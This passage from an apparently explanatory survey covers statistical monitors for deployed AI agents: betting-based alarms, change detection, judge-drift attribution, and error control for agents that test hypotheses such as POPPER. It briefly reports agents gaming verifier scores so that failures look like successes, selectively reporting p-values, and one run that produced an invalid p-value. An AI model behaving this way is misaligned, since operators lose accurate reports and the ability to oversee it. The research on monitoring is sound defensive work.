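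They also apply the method to daily rainfall in all 50 US states. The forecasts then have the right average for each state and the right correlations between states, when checked with linear functions of the weather data. For instance, if storms that hit Massachusetts usually hit Rhode Island too, the forecasts must reflect this. But the algorithm meets these requirements with a distribution that puts all its weight on about a hundred exact rainfall patterns. The guarantee doesn't cover testing whether the real rainfall matches one of those patterns, and anyone who ran that test would quickly see that the distribution was wrong.

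## Can a deployed agent be monitored continuously with few false alarms?

A forecasting method can only ensure that an agent passes the tests its developer built in, so operators have to keep checking the agent after they deploy it. They can do this with a betting monitor, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it raises a false alarm, however long it runs. But this guarantee requires the operators to know how a sound agent behaves, and they usually have to estimate that.

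### What a monitor needs

A betting monitor has four parts: a null hypothesis that describes sound behavior, a score for each step, a bet on the next score, and a level of capital that triggers an alarm. The coding agent's monitor used a pass rate of 0.9 as the null hypothesis, scored each patch as a pass or a failure, bet on a pass rate of 0.7, and raised an alarm when its capital reached 20.

Operators can use such a monitor for different jobs, and the null hypothesis changes with the job:

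- To stop a failing task early, they test the hypothesis that this task will succeed.
- To notice when an agent gets worse, they test the hypothesis that recent tasks resemble earlier ones.
- To estimate a failure rate, they bet against every possible rate at once and keep the rates that survive.

### Stopping a failing task

Suppose the coding agent takes 15 steps to write a patch. The operators want to stop a bad attempt at step 4, but there is no outcome to bet on until the tests run. They can instead use a verifier, a second model that scores each step by how promising the task looks so far.

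Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn these scores into alarms. Let p₁ be the distribution of score sequences on tasks that succeed and p₀ the distribution on tasks that fail. After t steps with scores S₁, …, S_t, the monitor's capital is

M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t).

If the task is going to succeed, M_t is a martingale, so it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. If the task is going to fail, no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm.

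Nobody knows p₀ and p₁, but Bayes' rule gives their ratio in terms of quantities that one can estimate:

M_t = [P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)] × [P(success) / P(failure)].

Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step on past tasks with known outcomes. If 60% of tasks succeed and the classifier gives the current task a 20% chance of success after three steps, then M_t is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6.

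Errors in the classifier mean that the estimated ratio is no longer exactly a martingale, so the threshold 1/α loses its guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take the threshold from data:

1. Collect n successful tasks that played no part in training the classifiers.
2. Record the highest value of M_t that each task reached, and sort these values.
3. Use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is the smallest number such that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability at most δ.

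With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration tasks, at most a share α of future successful tasks will trigger an alarm. For an overall level of 5%, α is set to 0.045 and δ to 0.005, which requires at least 116 successful calibration tasks. A 1% level requires 765. With too few, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. This guarantee would hold for any score, because it comes entirely from the calibration data. The betting theory only helps choose a score that catches failures quickly.

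They tested the method on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of factual or exam questions. The three agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call outside tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. In each case, they calibrated on 20% of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, at an allowed false alarm rate of 0.4.

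| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, alarm below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier score with a threshold from calibration data | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six datasets, and no other method that did so caught more failures. Still, an operator who stopped every flagged task on HotpotQA would lose nearly a third of the successful ones. Much of the problem is the verifier, which scored a successful task above a failed one only about 65% of the time.

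Stopping early also saved only a modest number of tokens on some datasets. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. The raw, recalibrated and thresholded verifier scores needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But skipping 16% of the problems at random would save as many tokens on average, with an expected accuracy of 48%. On the most favorable dataset, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which is clearly better than skipping at random.

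The limit on false alarms also applies to each task separately. At a 5% level, an agent that completes 1,000 tasks correctly a day could set off about 50 false alarms a day.

### Is a single threshold enough?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether the density ratios are worth the trouble. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed number, which is the same at every step. To limit the false alarm rate to ε, they choose the highest number for which

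(successful calibration tasks flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 successful calibration tasks and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of those tasks. This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter threshold keeps the rate within 5% for all but a small share of calibration sets, and E-valuator gives this kind of guarantee.

They compared both versions with two forms of E-valuator, one that takes its threshold from calibration data and an "anytime" one that uses Ville's threshold of 1/α. On mathematics problems, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Every monitor stayed within its false-alarm limit except the anytime form, which exceeded it on Mistral-7B at levels of 0.05 and 0.1, where operators would most want a guarantee. This is consistent with Ville's inequality, which applies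 to the true density ratio, whereas the monitor uses an estimate.

On mathematics, the stricter single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator. E-valuator caught the most failures in a set of conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the single thresholds caught the most in another set of harmful outputs. The single thresholds raised alarms earlier in all of these tests, and on mathematics they did so about halfway through a wrong solution.

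Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite. On HotpotQA, E-valuator took an average of 3.2 steps to catch a failure, while a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score took 4.3. The agents and verifiers differ between the two papers, and how delay is measured may also matter. Schirmer and colleagues average each monitor's delay only over the failures it caught. Suppose one monitor catches 50 failures, all halfway through the task, and another catches the same 50 at the same point plus 20 more at the 90% point. The second monitor is better if their false alarm rates are equal, yet its average delay is 61% of the task instead of 50%.

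A single threshold is easier to build and explain, so operators have good reason to try it first. Its main weakness is that its false alarm rate rises with the length of the task. Suppose each step of a sound task has an independent 1% chance of a score below the threshold. The false alarm rate is then 5% for five-step tasks but 18% for 20-step tasks, so a threshold calibrated on short tasks raises too many false alarms on long ones. An exact e-process would keep the false alarm rate within its limit at any length, but E-valuator with estimated ratios would also have to be recalibrated for longer tasks.

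The quality of the score can matter more than the choice between these methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral-7B's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught at a level of 0.3 fell from over 90% to about 50%. Even a score that ranks tasks well may be of little use, because a low false alarm rate depends on the few sound tasks with the worst scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on agents in which scores that ranked tasks well did not produce usable alarms at low false alarm rates.

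Operators who worry more about missed failures than false alarms can calibrate the threshold on failed tasks instead. The guarantee then limits the share of failures that go unnoticed, but not the false alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues say that E-valuator cannot give this guarantee, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that the same technique can be applied with the two hypotheses swapped.

### Noticing that an agent has changed

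An agent may work well for months and then get worse after a library update. To detect this without knowing what its scores normally look like, operators can test whether the stream of scores is *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. The usual tool is Vovk's conformal test martingale. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far and, if there are no ties, calculates

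p_n = (number of earlier scores below the new one + a random number between 0 and 1) / n.

If the newest of 100 scores is the fourth lowest, p_n is between 0.03 and 0.04. When the stream is exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the values of p_n are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The monitor can therefore bet that they will be low. One fair bet multiplies its capital by 1/(2√p_n), which is 2.5 when p_n is 0.04 and 0.625 when p_n is 0.64. A single low score has little effect, but a run of them makes the capital grow quickly. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that such a martingale tests whether the process as a whole has changed rather than whether one observation is unusual.

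This monitor compares the agent only with its own past. It would not flag an agent that promised a 90% pass rate if 70% of its patches have passed since the first day. It might, however, flag a sound agent that starts receiving harder tasks. Scores from after a change also join the comparison group, which makes the change harder to detect. If the agent gets worse after 100 tasks, about 80% of the scores in the group come from the worse period by task 500, and new low scores no longer stand out.

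Operators can limit false alarms by capping the probability that one ever happens or by setting an *average run length*, the average number of observations before a false alarm. If the average run length is finite, a false alarm will eventually happen with probability 1. False alarms can come early even when the average run length is long. If a monitor goes off immediately half the time and otherwise after 20,000 observations, its average run length is about 10,000.

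*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that older conformal monitors can be very slow to detect a change. A monitor that bets from the start loses capital while nothing is wrong, and it has to win back its losses after the change. The same happens to the monitor that bets at 0.7 against the coding agent. Over 1,000 patches with a true pass rate of 0.9, its capital shrinks to about e^(−116). If the pass rate then falls to 0.7, the monitor needs about 780 more patches for its capital to reach 20, compared with 19.5 if it started fresh.

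Their remedy is to open a new account at every observation, so that one always starts right after the change. To limit the lifetime false alarm probability, the starting amounts must add up to at most 1. In one of their simulations, the amounts are proportional to k^(−1.1), where k is the number of the observation. With these amounts, the account opened at the coding agent's patch 1,001 starts with about 0.00005 and, on its own, reaches 20 in about 84 patches.

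To set an average run length γ instead, the monitor starts every account at 1 and raises an alarm when their sum reaches γ. This is a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts method. Using the largest account instead of the sum gives a version of CUSUM, a classical method for detecting changes. With either rule, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. For γ = 10,000, that is at most 1% over the first 100 observations.

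Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of their best monitors is about ln T / D when the monitors limit the lifetime false alarm probability, and about ln γ / D when they have a set average run length, γ. Here T is the time of the change and D is the relative entropy of the new distribution from the old one. No monitor can have a shorter delay in the limit they study, where the change comes late. The delay of the older monitors could grow in proportion to T or √γ. In simulations where the average of the data jumped by 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted monitor detected the change up to about 350 times faster than the older martingale.

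These theorems assume independent observations before and after the change. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses classical CUSUM alarms and fits them only to healthy runs. Operators therefore don't need labeled failures, which may be scarce when they first deploy an agent.

### When the judge changes

Verifiers are often commercial models too, and their providers may update them without notice. A falling score can then mean that the agent got worse or that the verifier got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of examples that people have scored. The current verifier rescores one of them at regular intervals, and a second betting monitor tracks the gap between the verifier's scores and the human scores. Because the examples never change, only a change in the verifier can systematically move this gap. If the second monitor raises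 an alarm before the main one, or within a set period after it, the system attributes the change to the verifier.

Li tested this on a real update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The system detected a change in the judge in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also lowered the product's scores, the system identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, where the prompt had a larger effect, it identified the cause in all 240 runs.

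Li also ran a test that many companies use, which repeats an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A more conservative classical detector stayed within its false alarm limit but detected a real change in the judge only 8% of the time.

Averaging over everything an agent does can hide a local failure. When Li made quality fall slightly in one topic only, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but separate monitors for each topic did. Running more monitors requires a higher threshold for each. With 20 monitors and an overall false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold for each rises from 20 to 400. Detection time depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so this only doubles the wait.

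### Estimating a pass rate while testing

During an evaluation, operators usually want an estimate rather than an alarm. They can bet against every possible pass rate and keep the rates for which the bettor's capital is still below 20. These rates form a *confidence sequence*. With probability at least 95%, it contains the true rate at every moment, so the operators can stop whenever the range is narrow enough. If the bettor spreads its money evenly over all rates, the range is 0.37 to 0.92 after 14 passes in 20 patches, and 0.59 to 0.80 after 140 passes in 200.

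Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to narrow the range faster by choosing which benchmark questions to ask. They used earlier models' records to predict which questions the new model would get right, then asked the ones they expected to be most informative. In simulated tests with 500 questions, no selection rule was best throughout, and random selection was often competitive.

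This happens partly because a rule that favors some questions must give extra weight to answers to the rest. The monitor then has to make small bets to avoid going into debt. Suppose it is testing whether the new model's accuracy is 0.7. If every question is equally likely to be chosen, its largest safe bet that the accuracy is higher is 1/(0.7 + 1), or about 0.59. If some questions are a tenth as likely to be chosen as they would be at random, the limit falls to 1/(0.7 + 10), or about 0.09.

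The predictions come from a Bayesian model, but the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. The range just takes longer to narrow if the predictions are bad.

Sometimes nobody learns whether a decision was right. For example, when an agent changes a program to make it faster, the only evidence is noisy timings. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, keep two running e-values for each change, one against the claim that it helped and one against the claim that it did not. They combine these into upper and lower estimates of the share of changes that helped.

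Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked to propose up to 50 ways to speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. When only changes that cut running time by at least 5% counted, the lower estimate for Opus was about 0.15 and the upper estimate for Haiku was 0.11. This suggests that Opus made useful changes more often, but each model had only one run.

The method has to allow for agents that react to their own test results. In one of the paper's examples, a false alarm about a good change leads an agent to ship a bad "fix". In that example, a procedure with a 10% error limit misses the true number of good changes 14.5% of the time if it bets separately against each possible combination of good and bad changes. Using the same bets for all combinations reduces the error rate to 4.5%.

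### Agents that interact with each other

When several agents interact, sound behavior may depend on what the others do. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can expect to gain by changing only its own behavior. The score X is what an agent earned in a round minus what another action would have earned against the same opponents. The monitor multiplies its capital by 1 − λX, where λ is the size of the bet. If an agent earned 0.4 when another action would have earned 0.6, X is −0.2, and a bet of λ = 0.5 multiplies the capital by 1.1.

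The monitor keeps one account for each action of each agent. Two agents with two actions each have four accounts, so with a false alarm limit of 20%, the monitor raises an alarm when an account reaches 4/0.2 = 20. Gauthier and colleagues also give a rule that limits the expected share of false findings among the accounts it flags. This second rule raises an alarm if one account reaches 20 or two reach 10. In 300 simulated runs of a game with two weak deviations, it never raised an alarm later than the first rule.

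Small deviations take a long time to find. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and an agent could gain an average of η per round by switching, a monitor that spreads its money evenly over all bet sizes reaches a threshold b within an expected

12 × (ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5) / η²

rounds. In the simulated game, η was about 0.033, for which this bound is about 90,000 rounds, though the actual wait may be much shorter.

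Checking for equilibrium takes too much computation in games where the situation changes from round to round, so Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether an agent follows a known policy. They compare the probability of each action under that policy and under a suspected alternative. In simulated soccer and predator-prey games, detection took about four times as long when the deviation was half as large. This held even in the predator-prey game, where the monitor did not know the size of the deviation and split its betting money across several possible sizes.

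These monitors need either the payoffs of actions that nobody took or a full description of the intended policy, and operators of deployed agents may have neither. Departures from equilibrium are also not always bad. Two agents that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would trigger the alarm, because each could have earned more by defecting.

### What goes wrong in deployment

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to a model's earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model and its information sources. A threshold set using last month's tasks may then give far more false alarms than promised. The original betting game avoids this problem because it tests the forecast for each task separately. If tasks get harder and a coding agent correctly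 lowers its forecasts from 0.9 to 0.7, a monitor that bets against the forecasts should not raise an alarm, although a conformal monitor may well raise one. But betting against forecasts works only if the agent announces them and someone checks whether each task succeeded.

The monitor can miss failures if the scores are falsified or easy to manipulate. For example, if an agent learns to write steps that the verifier scores highly, its failures look like successes. The false alarm guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover missed failures. Operators can detect this problem only by independently checking some tasks, including ones the monitor did not flag.

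The null hypothesis may also become outdated. A new version of an agent may produce lower scores because it explains its doubts more openly, even if it succeeds more often. Xie recommends that operators respond to an alarm by recalibrating, switching to a fallback system, asking for human review or suspending a feature. Operators may need to stop relying on the old guarantees until they have recalibrated the monitor, which requires new tasks with known outcomes.

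### What a Bayesian monitor would do

A Bayesian could use the same classifier as E-valuator but would act on its output directly. The ratio M_t is a Bayes factor for failure against success, and the classifier's output is the posterior probability of success. A Bayesian would stop the task when the expected loss from continuing is larger than the expected loss from stopping. This depends on how often the agent usually succeeds, which Ville's threshold ignores:

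| Agent's usual success rate | Probability that the task will fail when M_t = 20 |
|---|---|
| 57% | 94% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 17% |

For a very reliable agent, most alarms at this level would therefore be false, even though fewer than 5% of its successful tasks trigger one.

Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which acting on the posterior seems to go wrong. A perfectly calibrated verifier gives 99% of tasks a 0.005 chance of success and the rest a 0.5 chance. An operator who stops every task whose chance of success is 0.01 or less will stop about half of the tasks that would have succeeded. A Bayesian can reply that each stopped task had only a 0.005 chance, so stopping it was right unless success is very valuable. If a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of finishing a task, the Bayesian would let these tasks continue.

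To detect a change, a Bayesian needs a prior for when it will happen. Suppose there is a small chance ρ of a change before each patch. The odds that a change has happened are about ρ times the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, so the starting amounts in the restarted accounts act as a prior over the date of the change. If the sum is 10,000, the probability of a change is about 91% when ρ is 1/1,000, but only 9% when ρ is 1/100,000. A betting monitor with an average run length of 10,000 would raise an alarm in both cases.

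Operators who know how often updates break their agent should use that rate to judge how seriously to take an alarm. If they are unsure of the rate, they can still divide the money among the accounts according to their best guess, because the limit on false alarms holds even if the guess is bad.

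## Can an agent trust the hypotheses it tests as it goes?

After a monitor raises an alarm, operators may ask an agent to find the cause. Suppose the coding agent suspects that a library update is breaking its patches. It compares failure rates before and after the update, sees a hint of a difference, then compares patches that use the library with patches that don't, and stops once the evidence looks strong enough. E-values keep their guarantee when the agent works this way, unlike ordinary p-values. Designers of medical trials had already developed methods for changing an experiment midway, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these methods are formally equivalent to tests based on sequential e-values.

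### How POPPER gathers evidence

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER in which language models design and run the experiments. The user supplies a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signaling protein of the immune system. The null hypothesis is that it does not. POPPER then repeats these steps:

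1. A language model proposes an experiment that should find no effect if the null hypothesis is true. It sees the p-values of earlier experiments and the column names of the available data, but not the data.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how well the experiment bears on the hypothesis. POPPER discards experiments with low scores.
3. Another agent writes and runs code for the experiment and reports a p-value.
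4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies its running total, which starts at 1, by the result.
5. If the total has reached 1/α, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it proposes another experiment, up to a fixed maximum.

The conversion is e = κ × p^(κ−1), where the developer fixes κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = 1/2, this is 1/(2√p), the bet that the conformal monitor used on ranks. A p-value above 0.25 then shrinks the total. If α is 0.1, the total must reach 10, which requires a single p-value of 0.0025 or three of 0.05.

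For ZAP70, the first experiment tested for physical interactions with related proteins and gave a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which multiplies the total by 23, to 61.5. The paper reports 30.8, which is what the total would be if the missing result had also halved it. Both numbers are above 10.

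Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the user's. If the total stays below 10, the user's hypothesis is unvalidated but not refuted. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes an agent closer to Karl Popper's idea. For each explanation it considers, the agent predicts the result of a concrete next step, so that a different result would refute the explanation. It then counts contradictions. This method needs no p-values, but a count of contradictions has no known error rate.

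### The theorem behind POPPER

Huang and colleagues prove that if the null hypothesis is true, POPPER validates the user's hypothesis with probability at most α. They make three assumptions:

- **Implication:** if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual experiment is true as well.
- **Sequential information:** the agents' training is independent of the data, and each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under its own null hypothesis, given the data used so far.
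- **Optional stopping:** the decision to stop depends only on data already used.

Let E_i be the total after i experiments and e_i the latest e-value. If the main null hypothesis is true, then

expected E_i given the past = E_{i−1} × (expected e_i given the past) ≤ E_{i−1}.

Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α to at most α.

### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields (the DiscoveryBench benchmark) and 20 genes that laboratory experiments had linked to interleukin-2. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data. The table shows how often each method validated false and true hypotheses, with the error limit set at 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model.

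| Method | DiscoveryBench: false | DiscoveryBench: true | Interleukin-2: false | Interleukin-2: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 64% | 8% | 58% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13% | 61% | 34% | 90% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31% | 74% | 26% | 80% |
| Ordinary coding agent (ReAct) | 8% | 38% | 0% | 1% |

POPPER stayed close to or below its limit and validated far more true hypotheses than the ordinary agent. On a third benchmark, about interferon-gamma, it validated 9% of false hypotheses and 59% of true ones. But shuffling also destroys misleading associations, such as those produced by a common cause, so these tests do not measure how often POPPER would mistake such an association for a real effect.

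The error rate depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 23% of the false hypotheses on DiscoveryBench and 78% on interleukin-2, while with o1 it validated 9% and 3%. The same theorem applies to both models, so the weaker one must have violated the theorem's assumptions. Newer models may satisfy them more often, but an operator would have to measure this for each model.

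Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tested interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rate and power were similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The study used only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so one mistake changes an error rate by 11 percentage points, and the comparison cannot rule out a large difference.

### Where the guarantee can break

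The ZAP70 example shows how easily the implication assumption can fail. T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and make most of the body's interleukin-2, so tissues with many T cells would show high activity of both genes even if neither affected the other. The hypothesis of no regulation therefore does not imply that the genes' activity is uncorrelated, and the second experiment arguably should not have counted. Without it, the total would be 11.5, barely above the threshold.

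The relevance checker catches some such experiments but is too lenient. It rated about 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, object that POPPER has so far only analyzed existing databases, and argue that agents' claims need new experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations. E-values can combine the results of these new experiments, but they can't turn a correlation into evidence of a cause.

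Faulty code can also produce an invalid p-value. In one run, POPPER planned to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The agent that ran the experiment instead looked up a score for RAB39A's activity in one type of white blood cell and converted it into a very small p-value. POPPER then validated a false hypothesis. One such mistake can outweigh every other experiment, because an invalid p-value of one in a million multiplies the total by 500.

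Reusing data breaks the sequential information assumption. Suppose an agent with a 1% error limit unwittingly runs the same test five times on the same data. Its total reaches 100 whenever the p-value is below about 0.04, so its error rate is about 4%. Using different tables doesn't solve the problem if they describe the same people. A model may also have read papers based on a public database, and could then propose tests on that database that the papers already reported as significant.

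Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, measured the effect of reusing evidence in simulations where an agent proposes changes to a model. No change truly helped in both required test environments, so any that passed, by reaching an e-value of 20, was a false positive. When the agent fixed each proposal before collecting evidence, 0.05% passed. When it picked the best-looking of 64 variants and judged it on the same evidence, 3.8% passed. Judging the chosen variant on fresh data instead reduced the rate to 0.06%. The 3.8% is still within the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, because Guo's test is very conservative, but a less conservative test might not have left that margin. Treating closely related observations as independent was much worse, letting 73% of proposals pass in another simulation, compared with 1.3% when Guo combined each related group into one observation.

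Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose an agent tries five independent analyses and reports only the smallest p-value. With κ = 1/2, the expected e-value when there is nothing to find is about 2.0, so the total doubles on average with each experiment. Huang and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting in 128 failed runs of POPPER, but other agents do it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents reanalyze the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's study of minimum wages. The reported p-values clustered just below 0.05, mostly because agents departed from the original analysis, for example by trying different measures of employment. How much they did this depended on the model and the context.

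An agent's instructions can determine the result even when each analysis looks reasonable. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855, which convert to e-values of 20 and 0.5.

Scientists usually guard against this by preregistration, publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration fails when the research instrument is a language model, because a researcher can try every analysis on the model before registering one. The paper proposes registering the plan for a model that does not exist yet.

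### Searching for surprises

POPPER needs a hypothesis to start with. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives only a dataset and looks for hypotheses worth testing. The system favors those with high *Bayesian surprise*, meaning that the results greatly change a model's belief.

AutoDiscovery measures the belief by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before and 3 times out of 30 after. AutoDiscovery adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", which makes the initial belief 25/32, or 0.78. It then pools both rounds of answers to get 28/62, or 0.45. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the hypothesis counts as surprising. AutoDiscovery originally measured the size of the surprise by the relative entropy of the new belief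 distribution from the old one. A revision in February 2026 replaced this with the change in average belief, here 0.33.

The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on an earlier branch. AutoDiscovery decides where to extend the tree by scoring each hypothesis H:

score(H) = average surprise in H's branch + C × √(2 ln N(parent of H) / N(H)).

N is the number of times the search has visited a branch, and C is a constant. The first term favors branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favors branches the search has visited less often.

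On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with advanced degrees in technical fields were surprised by about 67% of a sample of its surprising hypotheses. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model labeled surprising, they were surprised by 11%.

The pooling is only loosely Bayesian. It counts the model's 30 answers as 30 observations, regardless of how much data the experiment used. Agarwal and colleagues defend it with a test in which GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts for and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, while pooling gave 0.74. But if the facts on the two sides were equally strong, Bayes' rule would have left the belief at 0.96.

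A search for surprises also tends to find errors. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 500 hypotheses, and experiments give the wrong answer 5% of the time. About 24 of the surprises will be real discoveries, and about 24 will be wrong results on hypotheses the model had right. Human reviewers judged 98% of AutoDiscovery's experiments on one dataset to be valid and correctly coded, but even such an experiment can give a wrong result by chance.

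Some surprises are also repeats, because AutoDiscovery asks for the model's initial belief without telling it what the search has already found. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) first showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Rewarding only the surprises that remained did not help the search find more of them. The search found 31% more when it skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had already made more or less likely and favored ones unlike those already tested. Using earlier findings in this way brings AutoDiscovery closer to conditionalization, but a false finding can then distort the beliefs used to judge later ones.

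### Combining search with error control

An e-value remains valid no matter how the agent chose the hypothesis, as long as the agent tests it on new data. A developer could split a dataset in half at random, let AutoDiscovery search one half for surprises, and test the best hypotheses on the other half. The tests would have less power because each would use only half the data.

The model's beliefs cannot replace the e-values, however. In one variant of POPPER, Huang and colleagues had the model estimate how likely the results were under each hypothesis and used the ratio of the estimates as evidence. This variant validated 15% of false hypotheses on DiscoveryBench and 18% on interferon-gamma, above the 10% limit set for such errors. A model's beliefs can safely guide which bet to make, but the payoff must be fair under the null hypothesis.

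A search also produces many hypotheses, and POPPER limits the error rate for only one at a time. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, with a 10% error rate and 60% power. It will validate about 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so about three quarters of its findings will be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

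The e-BH procedure does this for K hypotheses. It ranks their e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at least K/(αk), and reports the top k. With K = 1,000 and α = 0.1, reporting 30 findings requires each to have an e-value of at least about 333. The procedure works because each false finding adds 1/k to the share of findings that are false. Its e-value e is at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αe/K. A false hypothesis has an expected e-value of at most 1, so each one adds at most α/K on average, and together they add at most α. The tests don't have to be independent.

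Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used this procedure with agents that look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English. Without error control, 40% to 95% of the patterns the agents reported were false. Using half the queries for the search and half for fresh tests, then applying e-BH, lowered that rate to around the 10% target but also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36%.

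Their method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss. Standard e-BH requires a limit on the number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high makes every test stricter than necessary. DISCO instead uses the number of hypotheses it actually tested. This could introduce bias, because the results influence how many hypotheses the agent tries. One version therefore shows the agent that picks hypotheses only a rough category for each e-value, and stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods while keeping the false discovery rate within its limit. Whether an agent can also reuse data or revise a hypothesis partway through is an open question. Fresh data are also easy to get here, because one can query the model again, but they rarely are in biology.

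### When each finding changes the next hypothesis

Some agents have to act on each finding before they test the next one. Guo considers an agent that improves a model step by step, where each change it adopts becomes the starting point for later proposals. When Guo's simulated agent applied a valid test to 500 useless proposals in turn, without correcting for how many it tested, it adopted at least one of them in 99.9% of runs.

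Guo's remedy requires an e-value of at least

1 / (α × γ_t × (R + 1))

to adopt proposal t, where R is the number of changes adopted so far and the shares γ_t add up to at most 1. With α = 0.1 and equal shares for 500 proposals, the threshold is 5,000 for the first adoption and 2,500 for the second. In 5,000 simulated runs, Guo's agents adopted no change that failed to help in both of the required test environments, but they found at most 25% of the good ones. A simpler rule based on average results found 87%, and only 3.4% of its adoptions were false, though it has no guarantee. Other rules can be less costly. In a separate simulation, one called e-LORD found 89% of good changes where Guo's default found 62%, and *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) develops further improvements.

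All of these rules require the agent to count every test it runs. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) therefore builds the count into the software that runs an agent's experiments, so the agent cannot test a hypothesis without updating its error budget.

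## What should an agent do when its model is wrong?

An agent that limits its false findings still has to act on its beliefs, which may be wrong from the start. The agent has a *bad prior* if it gives the true hypothesis too little weight. It has a *bad model* if none of its hypotheses is true, which is called misspecification.

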